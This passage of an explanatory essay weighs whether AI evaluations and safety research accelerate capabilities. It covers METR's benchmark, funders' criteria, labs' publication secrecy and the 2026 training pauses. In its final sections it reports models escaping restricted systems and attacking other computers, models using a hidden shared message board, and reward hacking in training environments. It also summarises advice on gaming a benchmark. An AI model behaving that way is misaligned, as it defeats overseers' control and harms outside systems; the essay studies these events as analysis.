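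The essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), by someone who had contributed a task to METR's collection, cites Sequoia's endorsement as evidence that the graph does more harm than good. It argues that investors and AI companies can do more with such information than the public can, whereas Christiano had expected published results to inform outsiders more than the industry. It compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat that rate as the pace they had to match, which helped make the prediction come true. The essay admits that governments may also have learned from the graph, and that this might outweigh the harm.

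Developers may have used the results too. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. METR had published short descriptions of the collection that supplied most of its tasks, so a company could buy or generate training data on the same topics, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. The post adds that OpenAI had openly targeted those abilities in its programming models, which might raise its scores even if it did not intend to game the test. Practice on a few topics could raise a model's score without much general progress. But if the model really does get better at machine learning and hacking, the company has advanced the abilities that METR most wanted to warn people about.

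A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied to such worries by describing what would happen if METR's time-horizon graph were mainly driving investment. Companies would ask METR how to improve their agents, customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked plans would contain targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher thought that companies already aimed to automate AI research, while the public did not yet know it was possible. METR had also avoided ranking companies and kept many of its tasks private. Someone at a leading company wrote that the company did care about long tasks, but that METR's test was not the reason. Both people had an interest in the answer, though the absence of leaked targets would be some evidence in METR's favour.

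The trend is a rough check on whether publishing the graph sped up progress. Between 2024 and the graph's publication, horizons doubled about every four months, faster than the long-run average. In September 2025 Rein thought, with low confidence, that this rate had continued. METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, or one doubling every three and a half months. That looks like a slight acceleration, but the estimates for individual models can be wrong by a factor of two. If the true growth was between threefold and twelvefold, the doubling time was between two and a half and nearly six months. These data are too imprecise to show an effect of a few weeks.

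Evaluators also publish results that discourage investment. In another METR experiment in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20 percent longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Anyone who counts Sequoia's enthusiasm against METR's work should also count such results in its favor. Tests also stop being much use as either targets or warnings once the best models solve almost all of their tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even its expanded collection of tasks had reached this point, calling it "nearly saturated".

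### Evaluators and the debate over slowing down

By the summer of 2026, the argument was about deliberately slowing AI development. In July, employees of the leading Western AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 1,134 entries on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous.

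The break-in at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation added to the alarm. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, notes that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months. In this case the test itself gave a system the opportunity to do damage, whereas evaluators usually worry that their results will help somebody build more dangerous systems.

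In 2026, Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. In the foundation's announcement, he wrote that capabilities had advanced very rapidly in the past year and that alignment remained a difficult technical problem. In his 2023 calculation, he gave double value to days when AI systems would be very powerful. If those days have now come, a day of acceleration does more harm than it did in 2023, and less time remains to regain any of what is lost. An argument that publishing capability results did little harm in 2023 therefore does not necessarily hold in 2026.

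Good measurements have also become more valuable, since an agreement to slow down is hard to enforce if nobody can tell how capable the systems are or what the companies are doing. Many people now want independent evaluators to check that companies keep such commitments. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants evaluators to investigate these questions as scientists would and to publish as much of the evidence as they can.

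Cotra's reasons overlap with Christiano's, but she also wants companies to learn from one another. Competitors find it awkward and legally risky to share details privately, so they rely on published reports, which usually say too little for another company to copy a safety method. Critics of evaluations had feared that companies would copy methods for building better agents. Cotra is mainly concerned with evidence about risk and how companies manage it, and she wants companies to copy one another's safety methods, though a detailed account of how a company trains or monitors its models could also help others build better agents.

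She adds that openness lets outsiders judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, included a methods appendix but not its prompts or code. Cotra says evaluators cannot publish everything because they have limited staff time and need to protect companies' intellectual property.

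## How funders have weighed the objection

Before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra oversaw grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research. In the summer of 2023, she wanted to pay researchers to build better tests of what language models can do in the real world, similar to those ARC Evals was running. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, because better tests might attract investment and help developers compare designs, but she thought the benefits were larger. The results might persuade people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and companies could commit to precautions that took effect once their models reached a given level. Before going ahead, she asked other people who worked on AI risk whether they would prefer that she not fund the work.

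### The unilateralist's curse

Cotra was guarding against a problem that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes mathematically. When several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, and each judges its value with some error, a harmful step will be taken if just one of them overestimates its value enough to act. In 1859, for example, a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

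If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their errors are independent, then:

**chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

In the paper's illustration, the project has a true value of −1 and people's estimates miss it by random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so *p* is about 16 percent. The last column of this table applies the same figures to a majority vote:

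| People able to act | Chance that somebody goes ahead | Chance that a majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting as one remedy. Someone who cannot consult the others can still allow for the curse by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else who could do it had decided against it. The answer is usually a reason for more caution.

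The reverse problem can arise when any member of a group can stop a project, because too few good projects then go ahead. If 30 people each wrongly reject a good project 5 percent of the time, at least one of them will object 79 percent of the time. A funder that waited for everyone's consent would therefore turn down most good ideas, and Cotra looked for a majority instead.

### Thirty answers

Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy researchers and people from MIRI. They received one page on the risks and benefits and about four pages on the grants she had in mind, and she asked for answers by 8 September. Thirty people replied. The main question was whether the call for proposals would be positive or negative, ignoring opportunity cost, meaning whatever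 else she could have done with her time:

| Answer | What the form said about confidence | People |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | About as confident as I ever get on debated questions of AI strategy | 11 |
| Lean positive | Less confident than on other such questions | 14 |
| No idea | A probability of about 50%, or one that swings around it | 4 |
| Lean negative | Less confident than on some other such questions | 1 |
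| Negative | About as confident as I ever get | 0 |

Of the 30, 25 were on the positive side, and Cotra counted 29 who would not vote to stop her. Their first reactions were more mixed, with 16 instinctively in favour and 11 torn. Seventeen people let her name them, including Christiano and Habryka, the opponents in the RLHF dispute, as well as Bostrom, Soares and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had opposed the project, 25 would have been in favour and 18 against. Cotra's choice of which 47 people to ask matters more than the missing replies, because in that worst case seven more opponents left off her list would have been enough for a tie. She had invited people to suggest individuals or schools of thought that she had overlooked, and nobody did.

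One forum commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra worked for a funder with a lot of influence over the field, she had picked the recipients herself, and her message began by saying what she wanted to launch. The answers were also not anonymous, and at least two of the people she named, Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, also worked at Open Philanthropy. These criticisms are fair, since someone who hopes for a grant has a reason not to call the funder's plan harmful. The replies do include frank doubts, some under people's own names, but hiding the names from Cotra would have been easy and made the result more convincing.

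The confidence scale also makes the result look more certain than it is. On the form, Cotra told respondents who thought the project 55 percent likely to be harmful to choose "Negative" if they were rarely more confident than that about AI strategy. Some of the 11 "Positive" answers may likewise have come from people who leaned only slightly that way.

A vote also ignores how much good or harm each person expects. If 25 people think a project will do 1 unit of good and one person thinks it will do 50 units of harm, the vote is 25 to 1 in favour even though the average estimate is negative. This is a disadvantage if the one person is right, but Bostrom and colleagues consider it an advantage of voting because it prevents a single extreme estimate from deciding the matter.

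Finally, voting corrects errors only if people make different ones. The respondents had all received the same summary of the arguments, and many knew one another's opinions, although most of them (25) rated the independence of their own views 4 or 5 out of 5. If they all underestimated how strongly investors would react to published measurements, for example, surveying more of them would not have corrected the error.

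Bostrom and colleagues also discuss who should have a vote. The simplest answer is everyone who could carry out the project, but that leaves out people who never acquired the means because they thought it a bad idea, and everyone else the project will affect. Cotra asked well beyond the group who could carry out the project, since few of the 47 people she surveyed could have launched a programme of this size, but she did not ask the general public or people who think faster AI is good. Her survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not defying the opinion of its own field, but much weaker evidence that the benefits outweighed the harm.

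### What the doubters wrote

Soares chose "No idea" and wrote, "I'd feel better about this if I expected it to help more." He thought the tests might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. He also thought that even good tests might achieve little, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once models became dangerous. He would have preferred work on hard limits to what AI systems may do, with tests to check that developers obeyed them.

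Soares mostly doubted the benefit and said little about acceleration. Such doubt can still decide the question, because a project with hardly any benefit is a mistake even if it speeds up AI only slightly. Part of his complaint was soon answered, at least formally, when 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some developers have promised to take particular steps if their models reach certain thresholds. But in 2025 Cotra's former colleagues themselves worried that capability tests were not good enough to support such promises.

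Habryka leaned positive on Cotra's project, though he favoured slowing AI down and had blamed RLHF for a good deal of acceleration. His support depended on what the money would buy. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training a leading language model on a large variety of games, but probably good to spend less than about $1 million on smaller amounts of further training. He was less sure that general interpretability research was worthwhile, even though it usually helps developers less, so he can't have been judging only by the risk of acceleration.

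Daniel Kokotajlo was positive but thought there was a 50 percent chance that Cotra had something better to do, which people were supposed to ignore when answering the main question. Jonathan Uesato was also positive, and surer about tests of specifically dangerous abilities, because they have less to do with making AI more capable in general. Eight people allowed Cotra to publish some of their answers. The one person who leaned negative was not among them, so that person's reasons are not public.

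### What Open Philanthropy would not fund

Cotra divided the project into two calls and announced them on 10 November in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). One was for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. The other was for studies of how language models affect the world, such as opinion polls, expert forecasts and randomised trials of whether AI makes people more productive. In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that such tests might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but concluded that the risks, "while real, were outweighed by the benefits". ARC Evals itself could not apply, because Cotra is married to Christiano, who ran its parent organisation.

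The main safeguard was an eligibility rule under which Open Philanthropy would not pay researchers to design better agents and test them on existing benchmarks. The slides for a webinar about the calls, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, applied this rule to both calls and mentioned a second safeguard, keeping some benchmarks private. This prevents developers from practising on the tasks, but it also makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

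The eligibility rule could not exclude agent design entirely. Every benchmark had to come with results from at least one agent, and a badly built agent would make the underlying model look weaker than it was. Researchers therefore had to build or borrow a reasonably good agent. Open Philanthropy accepted that some projects would also improve agents, as long as this was not their main purpose.

It also wanted benchmark tasks to resemble real work, with the hardest difficult enough to matter, such as tasks that would take an expert several hours. Scores should rise gradually as models improve, for example by giving partial credit for half-finished tasks. Gradual scores give the public earlier warning, but they also help developers see which of two failing models came closer to success.

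Open Philanthropy was willing to accept benchmarks with only 10 or 20 tasks, even if a single task cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run and needed people to grade it. Such a benchmark is good enough for testing each new model once, but far too slow and expensive for the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning requires. Open Philanthropy accepted this inconvenience for the sake of realism and did not present it as a safeguard. Even so, the inconvenience may have done more than the eligibility rule to limit how much the benchmarks helped developers.

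### The OpenDevin complaint

Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call in July 2024 after granting $25 million. That month, the forum user defun complained in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (2024) that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were building agents. Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton had received $1,045,620 for a benchmark of software engineering tasks, and Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, a company whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software by itself.

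defun did not show that any of the money went to OpenDevin, and Open Philanthropy described the Carnegie Mellon grant as support for a benchmark. The grant could still have helped indirectly. If Neubig's group would have built the benchmark anyway, the grant freed other money and staff time for whatever else the group wanted to do. A new benchmark would also give OpenDevin's developers something to test their agent on, as it would every other developer. The size of the first effect depends on what the group would have done without the grant, which outsiders do not know.

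Open Philanthropy had excluded certain kinds of projects, not the people who had worked on them. Narasimhan co-wrote ReAct and Reflexion, two of the four papers the call listed as examples of work Open Philanthropy would not fund. Neubig co-wrote WebArena, one of the examples of work it would fund. Researchers who know how to test agents have often learned by building them, so a funder that rejected everyone who builds agents would lose many of its best applicants.

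Owen, a commenter on *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, thought it could be right to fund the good part of someone's work even if another part was harmful, and that the grant might draw attention away from the harmful part. He thought a funder should be more careful when it cannot tell whether it got what it paid for, but that a benchmark is unusually easy to check. He also found the phrase "advancing capabilities" too crude, because he counted some capabilities work among the best things people could do and some among the worst.

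Owen therefore asked whether the benchmarks themselves would do good. They might speed up research by giving developers a target, and he thought this could become a bigger problem as AI came closer to having major effects. But he expected a new benchmark mostly to replace targets that were about as good, while giving the public information that nobody else was going to provide. This is the right form for a defence based on replaceability, because it depends on the harm being more likely than the benefit to happen anyway.

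This claim does not fit well with Open Philanthropy's reason for the call, which was that almost no existing benchmark measured these abilities. If that was true for everyone, developers had no equally good target for the new benchmarks to replace. Both claims can be true only if developers already had good private tests. The largest companies probably did, but the small teams behind open-source agents may not have. Owen ended up mildly sceptical of the grants for a different reason. He suspected that most benchmarks of this kind turn out to be disappointing.

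### The 2025 call

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a new call, this time for work on capability evaluations. By then, government institutes in the UK and the US had used two of the benchmarks it had funded, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is direct evidence of the benefit Cotra had hoped for. Evidence of harm would be developers using the same benchmarks to choose between training methods, but developers have little reason to announce that they do this.

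The main text of the new call, now on Coefficient Giving's website, treats acceleration as a danger that tests should detect. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, progress might become too fast for society to adapt, so the funder asked for tests of that ability. The 2023 call had discussed the possibility that the tests themselves would speed up AI. The closest thing to this in the new call's main text is a request for guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets".

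The funder also now preferred tests of particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of general ones, such as programming. This is close to Uesato's view in the survey. It should help, since fewer developers want to improve a model's hacking than its programming. It works less well for AI research, because the ability to automate AI research is both one of the most dangerous and one of the most valuable to a developer. A difficult, realistic test of that ability would be excellent for warning of the danger, but also for developers trying to improve the ability.

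Another part of the call invited studies of how much models gain from better prompts, further training and better agent software, and how quickly the returns diminish. Evaluators need such figures to decide how large a safety margin to add to a test result. A developer could use the same figures to decide which of these improvements to spend money on. Developers will learn little from a study that mainly describes methods they already use, but a funder can't be sure of that in advance.

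### Criteria at other funders

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in partnership with Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for a $20 million programme on safe AI systems. An announcement on the Alignment Forum, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, credits Open Philanthropy's support with making the programme possible. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excludes projects that would make systems safer mainly "as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", and gives accuracy on standard tasks as an example.

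Under this rule, researchers could not get funding simply to make a medical image classifier more accurate, even though a more accurate classifier makes fewer dangerous mistakes. They could get funding for a method that warns doctors about unusual scans, even if it also improved accuracy. The rule concerns how a project makes a system safer and does not limit side effects on capabilities. It is therefore good at screening out ordinary capability research that applicants describe as safety research, but it hardly addresses the externality objection, which is about real safety work.

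The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, came closer to the rule that he and Mazeika had proposed in 2022. Its SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. According to the announcement, *$250k in prizes*, the aim was to encourage progress in safety but not general advances in capabilities, so entries had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". Entrants normally had to publish their data, but if the data concerned a dangerous capability, the organisers would decide case by case whether to require publication. The competition attracted nearly 100 entries, and eight won prizes.

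Many of the benchmarks from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call would have had trouble meeting that standard, since a more capable agent was supposed to score higher on them. *AISN #53*, the Center's newsletter, reports that the SafeBench judges considered how much good would come from progress on each benchmark. The organisers were therefore hoping that developers would try to raise their scores, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to know the scores and would have been content if nobody tried to raise them. Insisting that a benchmark separate safety from capabilities makes sense when it is meant as a target, but would rule out any benchmark meant to measure capabilities.

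In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports work on AI risk, described a personal method of comparing proposals with a rough idea of a grant that is only just worth making. If a proposal costs three times as much as that grant, the manager asks whether 10 projects like it would do more good than 30 of the barely worthwhile ones. A manager using this method can subtract any harm done by speeding up AI from the good a project does, much as Christiano recommended. A very valuable project can still compare well despite some harm, but the method works only if the manager remembers to subtract the harm and gets its size roughly right.

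The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for first-round applications: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. None of the five concerns effects on AI capabilities. Each funder may also score full applications by its own criteria, so some may consider these effects privately. Applicants who asked about limits on publication learned that the funders would decide case by case.

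This may be partly because the UK government counts some of the effects that worry critics as benefits. When it announced the fund, it said solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", namely a lack of trust, and would help keep Britain competitive. The fund also offers venture capital to companies that turn alignment research into products. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for training language models with RLHF, is the institute's chief scientist.

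Funders with different rules might reach different decisions on one of the first projects. Its researchers will study a way of training models that should make the results easier to predict and steer. According to the AI Security Institute, they will also test whether a change to the attention mechanism can "speed up convergence and improve performance", that is, whether it makes models learn faster and end up better. NSF's rule would probably allow this, because the safety benefit is supposed to come from predictability, not higher scores. The more cautious version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule, under which safety research should not raise general capabilities at all, would not allow it. A manager comparing grants would have to estimate how likely the change is to work on large models and how soon somebody else would have tried it.

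## How laboratories and research groups have decided, 2018 to 2026

A funder mostly decides whether to pay for a project, while an organisation that does its own research has three ways to hold back. It can decline the work, do it but not publish it, or use the results internally without putting them into a product. Declining prevents any acceleration but also loses the safety benefit. Not publishing keeps other developers from copying a result, though the organisation may still build on it. Keeping a system out of products avoids the publicity and investment that Habryka blamed on ChatGPT, while researchers can go on learning from it.

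### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI's leader, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

The policy covered a new research programme in which MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI hoped the alternative would produce systems that people could understand and aim at chosen goals. Soares did not expect it to be faster or more convenient than ordinary machine learning, and wrote that it would not be classifying images any time soon.

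Soares still worried that a successful theory of alignment might help capabilities, because he could not tell in advance whether it would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. He thought it might take years to find out. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. If a number is between 4 and 9, for example, its square root is between 2 and 3. This protects people from hidden rounding errors but doesn't make calculations faster, so whoever discovers it can safely tell everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but the people who developed modern machine learning relied on it heavily.

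He worried less about this if powerful AI was close, because nobody would have time to turn a new theory into a better way of building AI. The argument for secrecy was therefore strongest if powerful AI was a long way off.

Most of Soares's other reasons for the new policy had nothing to do with acceleration. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders wanted to hear them. Researchers had also been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy they could explore an idea with colleagues and decide later whether to publish it. Soares expected this to speed up MIRI's research significantly overall, though his evidence was mainly what he and his colleagues had noticed about themselves.

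He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, raise money, get useful criticism and help people working on the same problems elsewhere. The longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

Two years later, in MIRI's strategy update of December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This doesn't show that secrecy was to blame, since ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly. But outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were bad or whether someone with different skills might have rescued them, and another group could spend years on the same failed approach. The secrecy probably prevented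 very little acceleration of AI capabilities, since the programme apparently produced nothing that a developer would have wanted, though MIRI could not have known this in 2018.

### Promises to publish less

OpenAI had made a milder promise in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. It was then publishing most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

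The clause is easy to apply to a faster training method or a study of AI regulation, but hard to apply to InstructGPT, which was both safety research and a better product. OpenAI published the research in detail. The Charter also did not restrict building more capable systems, and OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have enough influence over AI's effect on society.

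Conjecture, the company that later criticised Christiano's defence of RLHF, published a policy on hazardous information in July 2022. It dealt mainly with information that could speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Only named individuals could know about a project classed as secret, only a particular group about a private one, and anybody about a public one. The policy therefore also limited what colleagues could tell each other, which makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

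Conjecture did publish some of its research, including a December 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Anthropic and an independent group of researchers published larger studies of the technique in 2023, and for a while it was the most popular method in mechanistic interpretability. If Conjecture had classed the report as secret, other people would probably have tried the technique anyway, but the field might have started on it later, and Conjecture would have heard less about the technique's faults.

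Secrecy also makes it hard to hold a research group to account. A group with brilliant but dangerous ideas may publish as little as a group with no good ideas, and a donor or job applicant can't easily tell them apart. In the most restrictive step of Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme for interpretability papers, a group shows private drafts to a few trusted outsiders. This preserves some criticism, but it doesn't help the donor much unless the donor also trusts those outsiders.

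### Whether safety research needs the best models

MIRI could work in private on a modest budget because it did not need large neural networks. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that safety researchers needed such models, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as debate and constitutional AI, also work only on large models. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic thought vital research would go much more slowly if the most careful researchers always worked with models far behind the best ones.

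Anthropic admitted that this was a difficult trade-off, since it did not want safety research to speed up dangerous technology. It tried to limit the harm at the other two points. It generally did not publish capabilities research. It also did not release the first version of its chatbot, Claude, when training finished in the spring of 2022, and researchers used Claude for safety work instead. Anthropic began to offer it to customers about a year later, when the public could already use systems that were nearly as good.

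Christiano thought Anthropic's handling of the early Claude was a reasonable model of good behaviour, because the company had created almost no excitement even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought people should object to companies deliberately creating hype, not to safety research that makes products more viable. On this view, any harm from ChatGPT came mostly from how OpenAI launched it, and OpenAI could have done the same RLHF research without the launch.

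OpenAI made a similar argument for working with advanced models in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. It wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that treating safety and capabilities as separate was a mistake. It also said the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress should increase. But that ratio can increase while AI development gets much faster. If safety progress goes from 1 unit a year to 3, and capabilities progress from 10 to 20, the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15 even though capabilities are improving twice as fast.

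Christiano had defended RLHF against the externality objection, but he was much more sympathetic to the objection in this case. In a 2023 forum discussion, he argued that a laboratory should not build larger models faster in order to study safety problems sooner. He thought it should do the research that suits current models, look for ways to detect problems earlier, and prepare for better models as they become available.

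His first reason was that a laboratory that sets out to improve capabilities will speed them up more than one that improves them by accident. His second was that most of the apparent value of studying a new model early comes from finding the easiest results first, which researchers could find just as well later. He thought people had a systematic incentive to overvalue being first. He called the matter complicated and far from certain, but found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments unpersuasive.

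Christiano and the companies disagree about whether safety research that must wait for better models is postponed or lost. The answer depends on how much time and access researchers will have once the models arrive, as it does for Hendrycks and Mazeika's similar advice to wait.

Suppose, for example, that models become useful for serious alignment research in January 2026 and dangerous in January 2028, which gives researchers two years. If a laboratory speeds up all of AI development by a year, both dates move forward, so researchers still have two years, but everyone else has a year less to prepare. If the resulting competition also doubles the speed of development between the two dates, researchers have only one year. Reaching the frontier sooner gives them more time only if the laboratory gets its models well before its rivals do, or helps bring about a slowdown once the models are useful.

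By 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was arguing for such a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment risks in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

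This fits Christiano's view that later days are worth more than earlier ones, but it fits Anthropic's 2023 position less well. If researchers could learn so little about the main dangers from the models of that time, having the best ones did not justify much acceleration. Anthropic could answer that it needed to be at the frontier then to still be there in 2026, but that argument is much more about keeping its place in a race than about what safety researchers needed.

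In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thought the influence it brought was worth it. He asked people who turned down other companies because of a responsible practice at Anthropic to tell those companies why, and wrote that the companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He conceded that a company that is not in the lead can do this too, but less powerfully.

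The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its precautions. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate and because a company in second place could also set an example. Amodei's stories about job candidates are plausible evidence that the influence exists, but they don't show how much of it Anthropic would lose by being a few months behind, which is what matters for acceleration.

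### Secrecy that also protects a lead

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former employees said that papers had to pass a stricter review, and that papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. Some said the company was reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

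As these employees described it, the company was protecting its competitive position. The effect on other developers could still be the same as if it had been worried about acceleration, because they would learn of a useful method six months later in either case. The motive matters more for what the company does next. These are some of the signs that can help an outsider judge it:

| Decision | If the aim is to avoid acceleration | If the aim is to protect a lead |
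|---|---|---|
| Using the method in its own products | The company avoids or delays this | The company does it as soon as possible |
| Publishing safety results that embarrass it | The company publishes them | The company tends to hold them back |
| Showing private findings to independent safety experts | The company agrees, under confidentiality | The company sees little reason to |
| Losing customers or its lead | The company sometimes accepts this | The company avoids it |

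By these signs, Anthropic's decision to hold back the early Claude looks like restraint, since the company gave up publicity and income. Google DeepMind's reported delays in publishing research look more like an attempt to protect a lead, particularly if the company also held back unflattering results.

Companies can also have both motives. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size, training data and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Outsiders could not have known this without his answer, and companies seldom give one so frank.

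The two motives are hardest to separate when a company believes its own lead makes the world safer. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Both someone who fears acceleration and a shareholder who wants the company to stay ahead would want that information removed.

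Most of the signs in the table do not help here, because Anthropic had let METR see the evidence and there is no need to assume that its explanation was false. Outsiders can still ask how much they have to take on trust. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't weigh it for themselves.

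That is a loss even if METR did its job well. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works there, argues that outside scientists have different incentives when making such judgements, because they would suffer if people lost control of AI but gain much less than company employees do from going faster. Removing the evidence keeps it from those scientists as well as from competitors.

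### The slowdowns of 2026

Until 2026 the companies had mostly restricted what they published or released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed the training of new models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it paused mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a model called Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level the company classes as "Critical" in its safety rules. During the pause, it tested and strengthened the systems in which models train and began monitoring more of what the models do. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers looked for better evidence of alignment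 in smaller runs.

OpenAI reported large costs and delays to its research but did not say how much later it would release its models. The new monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. Fortune also noted that the company's rules committed it to a pause at the Critical level, so it was partly keeping an earlier promise.

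Two weeks later, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a practice task together with the simulated computer system where the model attempts it. In security tests that summer, Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic resumed most of the training after building a monitor for these environments, but kept some of them paused.

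Anthropic had also stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month in April. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and in some runs it had accidentally trained models on their chains of thought, which Korbak and colleagues had warned might make the reasoning less reliable. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its environments for faults, including broken tasks and tasks where a model could earn the reward by cheating.

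Its researchers trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, to find out what such faults can do. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted system and attacked other computers to complete a task. The same model before this training and several released Anthropic models did not misbehave to the same degree.

These slowdowns are good evidence that the companies will sometimes accept delays for safety. But the companies stopped capability work because the training itself was dangerous, whereas the externality objection is an argument for holding back safety work that might help capabilities. The repairs may even have advanced capabilities. A model that can earn its reward by cheating learns less of the skill that the task was supposed to teach, so better environments should also produce more capable models. Anthropic may therefore have later regained some of the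 month it lost in April, though it did not report any measurement of this.

In November Amodei announced two further measures. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

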